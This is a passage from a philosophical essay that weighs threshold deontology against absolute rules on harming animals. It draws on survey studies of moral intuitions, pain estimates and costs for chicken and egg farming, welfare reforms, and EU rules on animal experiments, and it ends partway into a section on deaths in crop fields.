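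In the first study, 905 participants each read about one of six species. The average rating was 2.85 for humans and 4.85 for pigs, with pandas, dogs, squirrels and chimpanzees in between. People were more willing to sacrifice animals than humans, but they still found sacrificing animals somewhat objectionable. Caviola and colleagues conclude that most people apply constraints to animals as well, and that they apply them less strongly the less they value the victims.

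A trolley case gave a similar result. Pushing one zebra off a footbridge to save five others received an average rating of 3.95, compared with 2.86 for pushing one human to save five. Redirecting the trolley with a switch averaged 5.03 for zebras and 4.19 for humans. How someone causes the death therefore seems to matter about as much for animals as for humans, which is hard to explain if people consider only the number of lives when animals are involved.

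To separate people's reluctance to do harm from their wish to bring about the best result, another study compared cases where harm would do more good overall with cases where it would not. Participants were much less reluctant to harm pigs than humans. Their wish for the best result was slightly stronger for pigs, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So the greater willingness to sacrifice pigs seems to come mainly from a weaker objection to harming them.

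In a further study, 142 participants considered victims and beneficiaries of different species:

| Act | Thought it right | Thought it never right, whatever the number saved |
|---|---|---|
| Killing 10 humans to save 100 pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| Killing 10 humans to save 100 humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| Killing 10 pigs to save 100 pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| Killing 10 pigs to save 100 humans | 85.9% | 14.8% |

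When the victims were pigs, it made little difference who benefited. Saving ten times as many lives was apparently enough for most people in either case.

Nearly all of these scenarios concern killing, so they are only indirect evidence about causing suffering. The exception is a study of 200 people recruited as students at the University of Oxford. They read about a plan for experiments that would cause pain but no lasting harm to either 50 young pigs or 50 human infants, and would help thousands of others of the same species. On a scale where 4 was neutral and higher scores were more permissive, the average was 5.39 for pigs and 4.34 for infants. Participants could give part of their £3 payment to a group opposing the research, and chose to give an average of 52 pence when it involved infants and 21 pence for pigs. The research and the group were fictional, and participants kept their money.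 People were more permissive here than in the vaccine studies, but that could be because pain is a lesser harm than death or because the experiments would help many more individuals.

### The role of species membership

Participants who thought a being could suffer more were generally more averse to harming it. When Caviola and colleagues described an imaginary alien species, participants found it more acceptable to sacrifice the aliens if they were unintelligent, but whether the aliens could feel pain made no difference.

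Neither intelligence nor the capacity to suffer fully explained the preference for humans. In one study, the humans had severe cognitive impairments and were less intelligent than the chimpanzees in the other version of the story. Participants thought the two groups could suffer about equally, but they still gave sacrificing the humans a lower rating on average (3.47) than sacrificing the chimpanzees (4.43).

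Another study compared puppies, which the story described as extremely sensitive to pain, with patients in a persistent vegetative state, who would never feel anything again. Participants said they would find it more unpleasant to harm the puppies, but they rated killing ten puppies to save a hundred as more permissible (3.80 on average) than killing ten patients to save a hundred (3.10).

The researchers also checked whether people favour humans because they feel closer to them. Some participants were told that the humans or dogs in the story were their own brothers or their own dogs, and others that they were strangers or unfamiliar dogs. This didn't significantly change the ratings, and participants remained more willing to sacrifice dogs than humans. Species membership seems to matter to many people for its own sake, a tendency that critics call speciesism.

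### How many lives would justify killing ten

Participants in the first vaccine study also gave the smallest number of lives saved that would make it right to kill ten, or answered "never" if no number would. The table gives medians from Caviola and colleagues and means from Kahane and Caviola, who limited the influence of extreme answers. Both exclude people who said "never".

| Species | Never right | Mean number saved | Median number saved |
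|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 65% | 201 | 100 |
| Pandas | 34% | 64 | 50 |
| Dogs | 36% | 60 | 50 |
| Squirrels | 39% | 59 | 50 |
| Chimpanzees | 30% | 53 | 45 |
| Pigs | 25% | 51 | 50 |

The multipliers are about 20 for humans and 5 for pigs using the means, and 10 and 5 using the medians. All are far below the 50-to-1 ratio in Nagel's example, which would require saving 500 people.

But almost two-thirds of the participants who read about humans were absolutists, who had no threshold, so the figure of 201 comes from only the most permissive third. The figure of 51 comes from three-quarters of those who read about pigs, probably including many who would have been absolutists about humans. Comparing 20 with 5 therefore understates how much more strongly people protect humans.

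The exact numbers also look unreliable. The median for humans is the same as the number at risk in the story participants had just read, so the story may have suggested it. In the study with victims and beneficiaries of different species, the share who said "never" about killing humans to save humans fell from 65% to 46.5%. That version was shorter and more abstract, and it may not have made clear that the victims would otherwise survive. The order of the species also depends on the measure. More people ruled out killing squirrels than killing dogs, but the average rating for sacrificing squirrels was more favourable.

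### What the answers mean

The median answer of 50 seems to show that most people don't just count lives when animals are involved. If they did, saving eleven pigs would have been enough to justify killing ten. Streiffer and Killoren agree that this is a problem for anyone who defends the hybrid view by appealing to intuitions about such cases, but they give three reasons for caution.

People can have utilitarian reasons for answers that look deontological. Someone might ask for a large margin because the vaccine could fail, or because people who get used to killing pigs for small gains will do it carelessly. Caviola and colleagues recorded participants' answers but not their reasoning. The study that separated reluctance to harm from concern for results doesn't settle this, since a utilitarian might think it useful for people to be reluctant to do harm.

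Streiffer and Killoren also object to treating any rating short of "absolutely morally right" as evidence of a constraint. A utilitarian can think that killing ten pigs is justified and still see their deaths as a strong reason against it. The results of one of the original studies support this objection, since participants rated destroying ten paintings or chairs to save a hundred at 5.83 on average, rather than 7. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have very weak constraints even against destroying objects. It seems at least as likely that many people avoid the end of the scale when something of value is lost.

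The third objection is that participants disagreed too much for any one view to count as common sense. Some ruled out killing members of any species. Others were absolutists about humans but not animals, which fits the hybrid view. Still others had a threshold for every species. Since each participant in the first vaccine study read about only one species, that study can't show how large these groups are. Kahane and Caviola accept that no view captures the vast majority of people's intuitions, but still think weighted constraints fit the overall pattern best.

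Caviola and colleagues describe an experiment by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) in which participants could press a button to redirect an electric shock from a cage of five mice to a cage holding one. In the real situation, 84% pressed it, but only 66% of those who read a description said they would. Surveys might therefore overstate how strongly people object to harming animals for a larger benefit, at least when people only have to redirect the harm.

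### From common answers to a correct threshold

Cook uses ordinary intuitions to set the threshold but excludes absolutist ones. He would therefore have to base the multiplier for killing humans on the third of participants who gave a number. It would be 10 or 20, depending on the type of average.

Kahane and Caviola make the more modest claim that widely shared intuitions can give a moral view some initial support, which it loses if the intuitions come from an unreliable source. They give reasons to distrust the intuitions about animals. In a study of 257 people, those with more speciesist attitudes also tended to have more racist and sexist ones, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.41. They also cite evidence that meat-eaters become more speciesist when they hear ethical arguments against eating meat, which suggests that some people adopt speciesist beliefs to defend eating it.

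They also describe a study in which 61% of adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs. Among children aged six to ten, 71% would save the dogs. The children's views of what dogs and humans can think and feel were broadly similar to the adults', so the preference for humans seems to develop later and for a reason other than beliefs about their minds. This doesn't show that the children are right, and 35% of them would save a single dog rather than a human.

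The correlations with prejudice are fairly modest, and a belief can be true even if many people hold it for bad reasons. The comparisons with impaired and unconscious patients are more troubling for a threshold deontologist who thinks constraints depend on what a being can think or feel. She can't use these answers to decide how much weaker the constraint protecting pigs should be, because part of the difference in status remains even when the animals can think and feel more than the patients. Kahane and Caviola conclude that, without such biases, people would see a considerably smaller gap in status between humans and animals. Narrowing the gap could mean raising the multiplier for pigs or lowering the one for humans, and Kahane and Caviola suggest that their results may give some reason to doubt the high status people give to severely impaired humans.

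The surveys are even less informative about *w*. Questions that weigh pigs against pigs can measure only the multiplier, and Kahane and Caviola note that their results don't directly support the idea that the same pain matters more in a human than in an animal. A threshold deontologist who took a multiplier of 5 from these studies would still need to decide how much a pig's pain counts before she could say whether a benefit to people was large enough to justify causing that pain.

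## Chicken and egg farming worked through with numbers

People slaughter about 74 billion chickens a year, almost ten for every person alive, according to Our World in Data's *Adopting slower-growing breeds of chicken would reduce animal suffering significantly*. They also keep about 7.5 billion hens for eggs, and as of 2021 most of those hens lived in cages. Chicken farming is a useful case for comparing an absolute rule with a threshold because researchers have tried to measure the harm.

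If *i* is how intense a pain is and *t* is how many hours it lasts, farming a bird passes the threshold when

*B* ≥ *m* × *w* × *i* × *t*

As with pigs, *m* is the multiplier and *w* is the weight given to the animal's suffering. If the bird has several kinds of pain, *i* × *t* is the sum over all of them.

### Estimating a chicken's pain

The best-known estimates come from the Welfare Footprint Institute, a research group. It sorts all unpleasant experiences, including fear and frustration, into four levels of pain. A bird can ignore Annoying pain most of the time. Hurtful pain is hard to ignore, but the bird still eats and forages. Disabling pain prevents all enjoyment. Excruciating pain is so bad that many people would rather die than endure it.

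Rethink Priorities' *Interrater reliability of the Cumulative Pain Framework* explains the method. Researchers divide a problem, such as a broken bone, into stages. They estimate how long each stage lasts and how much of that time the bird spends at each level of pain, then multiply by the share of birds that have the problem. If a problem causes ten hours of Disabling pain and 70% of birds have it, it adds seven hours to the average bird's total.

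The table shows rough totals per bird. The aviaries are indoor barns where hens can move around. The slower-growing chickens take 56 days to reach the weight that conventional chickens reach in 42.

| Bird | Hours of Disabling pain | Hours of Hurtful pain |
|---|---|---|
| Hen in a conventional cage | 431 | 4,053 |
| Hen in a cage-free aviary | 156 | 1,740 |
| Fast-growing meat chicken | 50 | 329 |
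| Slower-growing meat chicken | 17 | 250 |

The differences between systems are more reliable than the totals, but they are still very uncertain. Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* estimates that moving a hen from a cage to an aviary spares her 275 hours of Disabling pain (range 180 to 370). Switching to a slower-growing meat chicken avoids 33 hours of Disabling pain (range 13 to 53) and about 25 seconds of Excruciating pain. It also avoids 79 hours of Hurtful pain, but the range is −99 to 260, so slower-growing chickens might have more Hurtful pain because they live two weeks longer.

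The totals for meat chickens also leave out their parents. Farmers keep the parents of fast-growing chickens hungry, because birds bred to grow that fast would otherwise get too fat to stay healthy and reproduce. The institute estimates that a breeding hen spends at least 2,000 hours in Disabling pain from hunger. If she has 150 chicks, that adds at least 13 hours for each chicken people eat.

### How far to trust the estimates

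The method counts simultaneous pains separately, so the table's totals can exceed the number of hours in a hen's laying period. With Annoying pain included, the caged hen's total is about 11,150 hours, but sixty weeks of laying last only 10,080 hours, including nights. An hour in which a hen has both a broken bone and nowhere to forage counts as two hours of pain. That may be reasonable, but two pains together aren't necessarily twice as bad as one.

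About three-quarters of the caged hen's estimated Disabling pain (324 hours) depends on the judgement that a hen with nowhere to build a nest is often in Disabling rather than Hurtful pain. Hens do seem desperate to nest before they lay. But if this frustration is only Hurtful, aviaries lose their advantage over cages in Disabling pain and could be slightly worse on that measure, because hens there also break bones and peck each other. Hens in aviaries would still have much less Hurtful pain.

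Scientists disagree about exactly this kind of judgement. Rethink Priorities asked three poultry scientists to redo four of the institute's estimates from the same evidence. In most comparisons, a value inside one scientist's 95% range was more likely than not to fall outside another's. They agreed better about sudden harms, such as fractures during transport, than about lasting ones, such as heat stress. The institute's own estimates were generally lower than theirs, which supports its claim to be cautious. One of the low estimates, however, was for heat stress in slower-growing chickens, and too low a figure there would make the reform look better than it is. (The institute now combines the judgements of several people.)

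The estimates also omit many harms. The figures for meat chickens leave out infections and skin burns, and those for hens cover only the laying period. The Welfare Footprint Institute's forthcoming book *The Welfare Footprint of the Egg* will cover 140 kinds of experience from hatchery to slaughter, including those of male chicks. Much of the existing research comes from northern Europe, where the laws are stricter, so conditions elsewhere may well be worse.

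### What better systems cost

Wageningen University's *Impact of the European Chicken Commitment (ECC) broiler production system* compares conventional chicken with chicken raised to a higher standard, which requires slower-growing breeds and more space. Across six EU countries, the average cost of producing a kilogram of meat rises by about 19%, from €2.37 to €2.84. Greenhouse gas emissions rise by 11%. In the Netherlands, antibiotic use would fall by 80 to 85%.

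If a 2.5-kilogram chicken yields 1.5 kilograms of meat, the extra 46 cents avoids about 22 hours of Disabling pain, or 48 hours per euro. *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare with other food system priorities* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) gives a consistent estimate of 15 to 100 hours of intense pain avoided per extra dollar.

Combining the two sets of figures makes the reform look slightly better than it is, because they describe chickens that grow at different rates. According to Faunalytics' *The Impact Of The European Chicken Commitment*, the Wageningen researchers assumed a breed that reaches 2.8 kilograms in 49 days, or about 57 grams a day. The pain estimates are for a bird that gains only 45 or 46 grams a day. The slower-growing bird would probably cost more to raise, and the faster-growing one would probably suffer more.

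*U.S. conventional egg cost of production and prices* (Ibarburu, 2026) puts the cost of producing a dozen conventional eggs at about 79 cents in April 2026. The Humane League, which campaigns against cages, says cage-free eggs cost 19 cents more per dozen to produce. Agriculture Dive reports that they cost 8 to 19% more, which would add 6 to 15 cents to the 79. Shoppers may pay a much larger difference, since shops set their own prices.

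A hen lays about 320 eggs in the period the pain estimates cover. Even if cage-free eggs cost 19 cents more per dozen, paying the difference on one dozen therefore avoids about ten hours of Disabling pain and 87 hours of Hurtful pain.

### The break-even calculation

To compare this pain with the benefits, let one unit be an hour of Hurtful pain in a person, roughly a bad headache. Suppose an hour of Disabling pain is ten times as bad, and ignore the other two levels for now. A kilogram of conventional chicken then involves about 550 units of pain before any discount for the bird's status, and a kilogram of slower-growing chicken involves about 280.

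The table shows the minimum benefit that a kilogram of conventional chicken must provide, measured in hours of Hurtful pain for a person. A multiplier of 1 represents the hybrid view, in which constraints protect only people, and the multiplier of 5 comes from the surveys about sacrificing pigs.

| Multiplier | A chicken's pain counts for 1/10 | 1/100 | 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 hours | 5.5 hours | 33 minutes |
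| 5 | 275 hours | 27.5 hours | 2.75 hours |
| 50 | 2,750 hours | 275 hours | 27.5 hours |
| Absolute rule that covers chickens | Never enough | Never enough | Never enough |

A kilogram of chicken makes about seven meals. For most people in rich countries, the benefit is how much better those meals are than the best meals they could have without it. One way to measure this is to ask how long a headache someone would put up with to have the chicken. Suppose the answer is half an hour, or about four minutes per meal. With a multiplier of 1, eating the chicken is then permissible only if a chicken's pain counts for less than about 1/1,100 as much as a person's. With a multiplier of 5, the figure is about 1/5,500.

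Some of the other assumptions matter almost as much:

- If Disabling pain is a hundred times as bad as Hurtful pain, rather than ten times, the harm is more than six times as large. If it is only twice as bad, the harm is about half as large.
- A kilogram of conventional chicken also involves about 21 seconds of Excruciating pain. If this is 100,000 times as bad as Hurtful pain, it roughly doubles the total.
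- If the researchers have overestimated the hours by a factor of ten, the chicken passes with a multiplier of 1 as long as a chicken's pain counts for less than about 1/110.

The pain levels also describe how much a pain disrupts a bird's behaviour, and a pain that stops a chicken from doing anything else might still feel much less intense than one that does the same to a person. Someone who thinks so should lower *i*, even if she thinks equal pains matter equally. This is probably the best reason to doubt the totals in the table, because studies of behaviour can't easily settle how intense a chicken's pain feels.

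A threshold deontologist who gives enjoyment no weight doesn't need any of these numbers to reject farming chickens for more enjoyable meals. Someone who accepts limited aggregation might not need them either, unless chickens have very low moral status.

### How many moral views condemn factory farming

The philosopher David DeGrazia argues in *Moral Vegetarianism from a Very Broad Basis* (2009) that people don't have to believe in animal rights, or in giving animals equal consideration, to think it wrong to buy factory-farmed meat. It is enough to think that animals matter to some significant degree and that it is wrong to support a practice that does them enormous harm for no good reason.

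The calculation mostly supports DeGrazia. Anyone who thinks a chicken's pain counts for a hundredth as much as a person's should reject conventional chicken even with a multiplier of 1, unless seven chicken dinners are worth more than five hours of headache. So a utilitarian, a threshold deontologist and an absolutist whose rule covers chickens can all reject it. But this conclusion depends heavily on what "some significant degree" means. Someone who puts the figure at 1/10,000 still thinks that torturing a chicken for no reason is wrong, but can accept conventional chicken with a multiplier of 5.

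This person has a limited defence of factory farming, but it covers less than it seems to. The benefit of farming chickens the cheapest way, rather than a better way, is mainly the 46 cents saved per kilogram, and each kilogram involves about 270 extra units of pain. If a chicken's pain counts for a hundredth as much as a person's, the saving is 17 cents for each hour of headache, and most people would happily pay more than that to be rid of an hour's headache. At 1/1,000 it is €1.70 an hour, which many people would still pay. The cheaper system starts to look clearly worthwhile only at about 1/10,000, or €17 an hour, and a multiplier of 5 reduces even that to €3.40. The extra greenhouse gases don't change this much, because they come to about half a kilogram per kilogram of meat, which would cost less than five cents at €100 a tonne.

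### Nutrition and jobs

Eating an egg every day could also make a child who gets very little protein much healthier. This prevents a harm, so even threshold deontologists who ignore enjoyment should count it. Each egg from a caged hen involves about 26 units of pain. If a hen's pain counts for a hundredth as much as a person's and the multiplier is 5, a year of daily eggs has to prevent the equivalent of about 475 hours of Hurtful pain to be justified. Preventing serious malnutrition could easily be worth that much.

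The threshold deontologist would therefore let the child have the eggs if nothing less harmful, such as beans or a supplement, would do as well. An absolutist whose rule covers hens would not let anyone cage hens for this purpose. The two views disagree about this case, and real cases like it are not rare. But they justify only a small part of the industry, since most people who eat eggs in rich countries have plenty of other food.

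Farming also gives people work. The typical Dutch farm in the Wageningen study keeps 90,000 conventional chickens at a time and raises more than seven flocks a year, or about 670,000 birds. If their pain counts for a hundredth as much as a person's, the farm causes as much suffering each year as keeping about 630 people in Hurtful pain around the clock. No family's livelihood is worth that, even with a multiplier of 1. The jobs don't depend entirely on chickens, because people who stop buying chicken buy something else, which others have to produce. Jobs are a good reason to help farmers change what they do, and perhaps to give them time to do it.

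### Chickens with good lives

Farming doesn't benefit chickens whose lives are bad, though its defenders sometimes say that chickens benefit because they wouldn't exist if nobody ate them. A chicken is awake for about 17 hours a day, so a conventional one has about 714 waking hours before slaughter. If its pains don't overlap, it spends 379 of those hours in Disabling or Hurtful pain, which leaves 335. To make up for 830 units of pain, each remaining hour would have to be about two and a half times as good as an hour of Hurtful pain is bad, which is hard to believe of life in a crowded shed.

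The slower-growing chicken does much better. It has about 685 waking hours left over to make up for 420 units of pain, so each of those hours needs to be only about 0.6 times as good as an hour of Hurtful pain is bad. That might be possible on a farm with grass and space, although the estimates leave out many harms.

In *Eating Animals the Nice Way* (2008), McMahan discusses farms where animals live well. He argues that it may be fine to bring such an animal into existence, but that once it exists, it has an interest in going on living. Anyone who wants to eat it has to weigh that interest against the difference between a meal with meat and a meal without. The interest still counts even though the farmer created the animal, just as parents who have a child for some purpose of their own can't later kill the child for that purpose.

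McMahan also imagines animals genetically altered to die young, just when their meat tastes best, so that nobody has to kill them. If that practice is acceptable, it is difficult to explain why it is wrong to give otherwise similar animals an equally good life and then kill them painlessly at the same age. A consequentialist may see no difference between the two practices. A deontologist can say that only the second involves killing, but this isn't very satisfying, because the farmer in the first case chose to create animals that would die young.

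Absolutists can disagree about which farms are permissible. Regan's rule against using animals as resources forbids even the kindest farm. An absolute rule against causing severe suffering would allow a farm where the animals never suffer severely, and an absolutist who holds this rule could then weigh the killing against the benefits much as a threshold deontologist would.

### Whether the buyer causes the suffering

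The chicken in the shop is already dead, so buying it can't hurt that bird. The purchase can still change how many chickens farmers raise next.

Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) considers a butcher who orders chickens by the crate. If each crate holds 25 and the butcher orders another after every 25 sales, most customers make no difference, but every 25th causes an order for 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know where she comes in the sequence has a 1/25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so on average she is responsible for one. The size of the crate doesn't matter, because with *n* birds the average is still (1/*n*) × *n* = 1.

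The average is a little lower in real markets because when one person stops buying chicken, the price falls slightly and other people buy more. The economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk estimate in *Compassion by the Pound* (2011) that eating one pound less chicken reduces production by about 0.76 pounds. For eggs, the figure is about 0.91.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that supply chains have so much waste and slack that an individual purchase may have far less effect than the average. That could be true of some purchases. But farmers would raise hardly any chickens if nobody bought them, so if many purchases have almost no effect, others must have a much larger one. A customer can't excuse herself unless she has some reason to think her purchase is one of those with almost no effect.

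A threshold deontologist who multiplies harms by their probability can treat buying a chicken as causing about three-quarters of a chicken's suffering. This lowers every figure in the break-even table by a quarter, which changes very little.

An absolutist with a risk threshold gets stranger results. Suppose she forbids any act with more than a 5% chance of causing severe suffering:

| Birds per crate | Chance that one purchase triggers an order | Average number of extra birds | Absolute rule |
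|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1 | Forbids buying |
| 25 | 4% | 1 | Doesn't forbid it |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1 | Doesn't forbid it |

It is odd that a shopper is permitted to buy from a supermarket but not from a small butcher when the expected suffering is the same. The chance of triggering an order also grows with each purchase, and after she has bought 17 chickens from crates of 25, the chance that she has triggered at least one is about 50%.

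The absolutist can still object to buying supermarket chicken, even though only the farmer breaks her absolute rule. When the risk is below her threshold, she compares the expected harm with the benefit, and the harm of buying chicken for dinner is usually greater unless a chicken's pain counts for very little. She can also have a separate rule against paying people to do wrong, which would apply whether or not her own purchase changes anything. Both the absolutist and the threshold deontologist will probably tell the shopper to buy something else.

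### Supporting welfare reforms

On 25 November 2026, the EU's General Court ruled that the European Commission couldn't indefinitely delay the cage ban it had promised in 2021. Økologisk Nu's *Animal lovers rejoice after "historic victory"* (2026) reports that the Commission now has to produce a new timetable. A leaked plan would give egg farmers a 12-year transition, according to FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026).

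Some opponents of farming don't want to campaign for such reforms. The legal scholar Gary Francione has argued since *Rain Without Thunder* (1996) that welfare reforms do little for animals and make people more comfortable about eating them. He thinks campaigners should ask people to become vegan instead, because asking for bigger cages or kinder slaughter suggests that there is an acceptable way to exploit animals.

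PETA's *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen Suffering* (2026) makes a similar case about eggs. Cage-free hens in crowded barns breathe more dust and ammonia than caged hens, break more bones and peck each other more. PETA, an animal rights group, says nobody should support either system.

These are real problems, but the pain estimates already include fractures and pecking, and aviary hens still suffer much less. With Disabling pain counted ten times, a caged hen has about 8,360 units of pain and an aviary hen about 3,300. Lung disease from the dust isn't among the main harms in the estimates. It would have to add about 500 hours of Disabling pain for the average hen to cancel the aviaries' advantage.

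*The environmental cost of welfare-driven policy changes in UK egg production* (2026) warns that restricting cages could mean more hens, more deaths and more slaughter for the same number of eggs. But total pain would rise only if farmers kept more than two and a half times as many hens, or about 1.7 times as many if a hen's frustration at having no nest is only Hurtful.

Francione's worry about complacency is harder to measure, but we can estimate how long a delay would cancel out a reform's benefit. Suppose that people would stop farming hens in 40 years without any reform, and that an immediate switch to aviaries would cut the hens' pain by about 60% but prolong farming by making people feel better about eggs. The switch would still reduce total suffering unless it delayed the end of farming by more than about 61 years. The reform could plausibly end farming sooner instead, as the political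 theorist Robert Garner argues in *The Animal Rights Debate* (2010), a book he wrote with Francione. People who have accepted that a hen's suffering matters enough to ban cages may more readily accept the next restriction.

An absolute rule against causing suffering doesn't settle this argument, because a campaigner who persuades a farmer to get rid of cages isn't the one keeping the hens. She can think the aviary is absolutely wrong and still prefer it to a cage, just as an opponent of slavery could support a law against whipping. The rule would become relevant if she helped design the aviaries or took a fee for certifying their eggs as humane. Otherwise, the absolutist and the threshold deontologist can both support the reform, and any disagreement between them will probably be about its effects.

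### Eating meat and paying to prevent suffering elsewhere

Some people eat meat and donate to animal charities to make up for it. If 46 cents per kilogram is enough to persuade a farmer to raise slower-growing chickens, preventing as much pain as one conventional chicken suffers costs about €1.40, which seems like a good deal for anyone who likes chicken.

The philosopher William MacAskill contrasts this with carbon offsets in *Doing Good Better* (2015). Emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide and preventing another tonne may never harm anybody, because the total in the atmosphere doesn't change. But someone who eats a chicken and donates €1.40 has still made one group of chickens suffer, even though the donation helps a different group.

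A consequentialist would prefer her to donate without eating the chicken, but would consider doing both no worse than doing neither. An absolutist whose rule covers the purchase would say she must not buy the chicken, however much she donates.

For a threshold deontologist, the donation doesn't count towards justifying the meal, however large it is. *B* includes only the good that she can't achieve without breaking the constraint, and she could donate and eat lentils instead. She might reply that she wouldn't donate if she had to give up chicken. Even if that is true, she could choose to donate anyway. If the donation did count, a multiplier of 5 would require her to prevent five times as much pain as she caused, which would cost about €7. The status weight drops out of this calculation because chickens are on both sides.

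The two views give different verdicts only if the meal is necessary for the donation. Suppose an uncle offers to give €100 to improve chicken farms, but only if his vegetarian niece eats a whole conventionally farmed chicken, and she can't persuade him to give the money any other way. The donation would prevent about 70 times as much suffering as her chicken involved, so the threshold deontologist would tell her to eat it even with a multiplier of 50. An absolutist whose rule covers buying or eating the chicken would tell her to refuse.

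## Animal experiments, crop deaths and other cases that divide the two views

Absolutists and threshold deontologists can agree that most chicken farming is wrong, since a nicer dinner is a small benefit. Medical research can have much larger benefits. In 1922 Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old boy with diabetes, became the first patient to receive insulin, which researchers had developed by experimenting on dogs. He lived to 27. A threshold deontologist can think that enough benefits like this justify making some dogs suffer, but an absolutist whose rule covers dogs can't.

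### Korsgaard's argument

Kant thought people could use animals however they liked, because animals can't make moral laws or follow them. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing* that Kant overlooked part of what people claim for themselves:

1. When someone pursues what is good for her, she treats it as good absolutely, and expects other people to respect it.
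2. She makes this claim simply as a creature for whom things can be good or bad.
3. Animals are also creatures for whom things can be good or bad.
4. So she can't consistently make the claim for herself and reject it for animals, which means that animals are ends in themselves.
5. Nobody may sacrifice the good of an end in itself just because doing so promotes the good of someone else.
6. Painful, invasive or fatal experiments do exactly that, so they are wrong.

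Korsgaard thinks this would hold even if pain always mattered less to animals than to people. Because her rule is absolute, the weight *w* does not change her conclusion.

The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. Korsgaard says in the first step that people claim absolute value for their own good only as long as this is compatible with the good of others. When a dog's good conflicts with a diabetic's, that claim doesn't settle whose good should come first. A threshold deontologist can accept that the dog is an end in itself, refuse to hurt it for a modest benefit, and still hurt it for an enormous one.

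Korsgaard also raises four problems for people who defend experiments by weighing harms against benefits, one of which is that the same reasoning would permit experiments on people. Peter Singer accepts this, and has written that it would be right to experiment on a brain-damaged human if that were the only way to save several lives. A threshold deontologist can rule out most such experiments by using a high multiplier for people. Korsgaard says it is "simply inconsistent" to give people Kantian protection while weighing up animals' interests, but this objection applies only to the hybrid view, not to a threshold that protects both people and animals.

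Another problem is that when two creatures are each in pain, neither feels both pains, so there is no one for whom two pains are worse than one. This is the separateness of persons again, extended to animals, and it faces the same reply, that if losses never add up, there is no reason to save five rather than one.

Korsgaard's third problem is that nobody can count the animals who suffered for a particular cure. Scientists have been cutting up animals since Roman times, and many experiments taught them only that an approach didn't work. This makes it very hard to say whether animal research as a whole has been worth it. The problem matters less to a committee deciding on the next experiment, because refusing permission won't help animals who have already suffered. But the committee still has to guess how likely the experiment is to help anyone.

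Finally, Korsgaard objects to the phrase "saving lives" because everybody dies eventually, so research can only extend lives. That is true, but thirteen more years were a large benefit to Thompson, whether or not we call that saving his life.

The committee's guess about how likely an experiment is to succeed can easily decide whether it is allowed. Suppose an experiment puts 100 mice in Disabling pain for three days, and a mouse's pain counts a hundredth as much as a person's. In the units used for chickens, this is as bad as 720 hours of Hurtful pain in a person. If the experiment leads to a new treatment, it will spare 100,000 people 1,000 hours of Hurtful pain each. The numbers in brackets are the hours that each multiplier requires.

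| Chance of a treatment | Expected benefit | Multiplier of 5 (3,600) | Multiplier of 50 (36,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 hours | Permit | Permit |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 hours | Permit | Forbid |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 hours | Forbid | Forbid |

Few people could tell whether a basic biology project has a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a treatment, and researchers who apply for permission have an incentive to be optimistic.

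### How European law handles experiments

The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU on the protection of animals used for scientific purposes* (2010) requires an official evaluation of each project before it starts, including whether the expected outcome justifies the harm to the animals. It also bars researchers from using live animals if EU law recognises another way to get the same result. This second rule resembles a threshold deontologist's refusal to count any benefit that is available by harmless means.

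But the directive doesn't include a multiplier, so one authority could approve any project whose benefits slightly exceed its harms, while another could require benefits fifty times as large. According to the European Commission's *Union overview on the implementation of Directive 2010/63/EU* (2024), 363 authorities evaluate projects in the EU and Norway. The Commission warns that having many authorities for the same task increases the risk of inconsistency.

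The directive replaces this weighing with a ban when a procedure involves severe pain, suffering or distress that is likely to last a long time and that nobody can relieve. This "upper limit" is a threshold of harm, whereas a threshold deontologist's threshold is an amount of good. It is more like Fried's line around torture, because officials may weigh benefits below it but not above it.

The ban has an exception, called a safeguard clause. A government may provisionally allow a forbidden procedure for "exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons". It must immediately tell the European Commission, which consults a committee and then either authorises the procedure for a limited time or makes the government withdraw its permission. The ban on using great apes has a similar exception for work that is essential to preserve their species or to deal with an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening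 or debilitating human disease. These exceptions make the law closer to threshold deontology with a very high threshold than to absolutism.

People disagree about whether the restriction is absolute. Jörgensen, Lindsjö and colleagues (2021) call it absolute in *Reviewing the Review*, a study of how Swedish committees assess animal research. In *Brexit*, an article on British law after the country left the EU, Dunn (2021) cites the ethicists Tom Beauchamp and David Morton, who say the safeguard clause means there is no "absolutely binding upper limit". The disagreement seems to have made no practical difference, at least up to 2021. Dunn reports that no member state had used the clause since the directive took effect in 2013, and Jörgensen and colleagues found that none had asked for an exemption.

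This looks like good evidence that a high enough threshold works just like an absolute rule, but it could also mean that authorities rarely classify anything as over the limit. The European Commission's *Summary report on statistical information on the use of animals in procedures* (2026) counts 703,461 severe uses of animals in the EU and Norway in 2023 (8.7% of all uses), down from 976,445 in 2018. "Severe" covers long-lasting moderate pain as well as severe pain, so many of these uses would be legal on any reading. The statistics don't show how long the pain lasted or whether anyone could have relieved it.

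Dunn reports complaints that there is little guidance on what "cannot be ameliorated" means. If researchers plan to kill an animal once it becomes very ill, they can argue that its suffering won't last long. A Norwegian working group tried to give examples for fish in *Guidance on the severity classification of scientific procedures involving fish* (2011). It classed as above the limit some tests in which researchers infect fish and record how long they survive, unless the disease kills quickly. In 2023, laboratories reported 16,822 severe uses of fish to test the strength of batches of products such as vaccines. Some of these could well have exceeded the limit as the working group interpreted it, though the figures can't prove it.

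An absolutist who forbids making animals suffer severely would ban far more than the law does. A threshold deontologist should also object to some legal procedures, whatever her multiplier. One example is producing antibodies in a mouse's abdomen, which swells with fluid. This method accounted for 34,229 severe uses in 2023, almost all in France. Laboratories can usually produce the same antibodies in cell cultures, so the only real benefit of using mice is lower cost or greater convenience.

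### Deaths in crop fields

A literal rule against causing suffering is also hard to reconcile with growing grain for bread. Harvesters crush mice and destroy the cover that hides them from predators, and farmers poison rodents to protect their grain.

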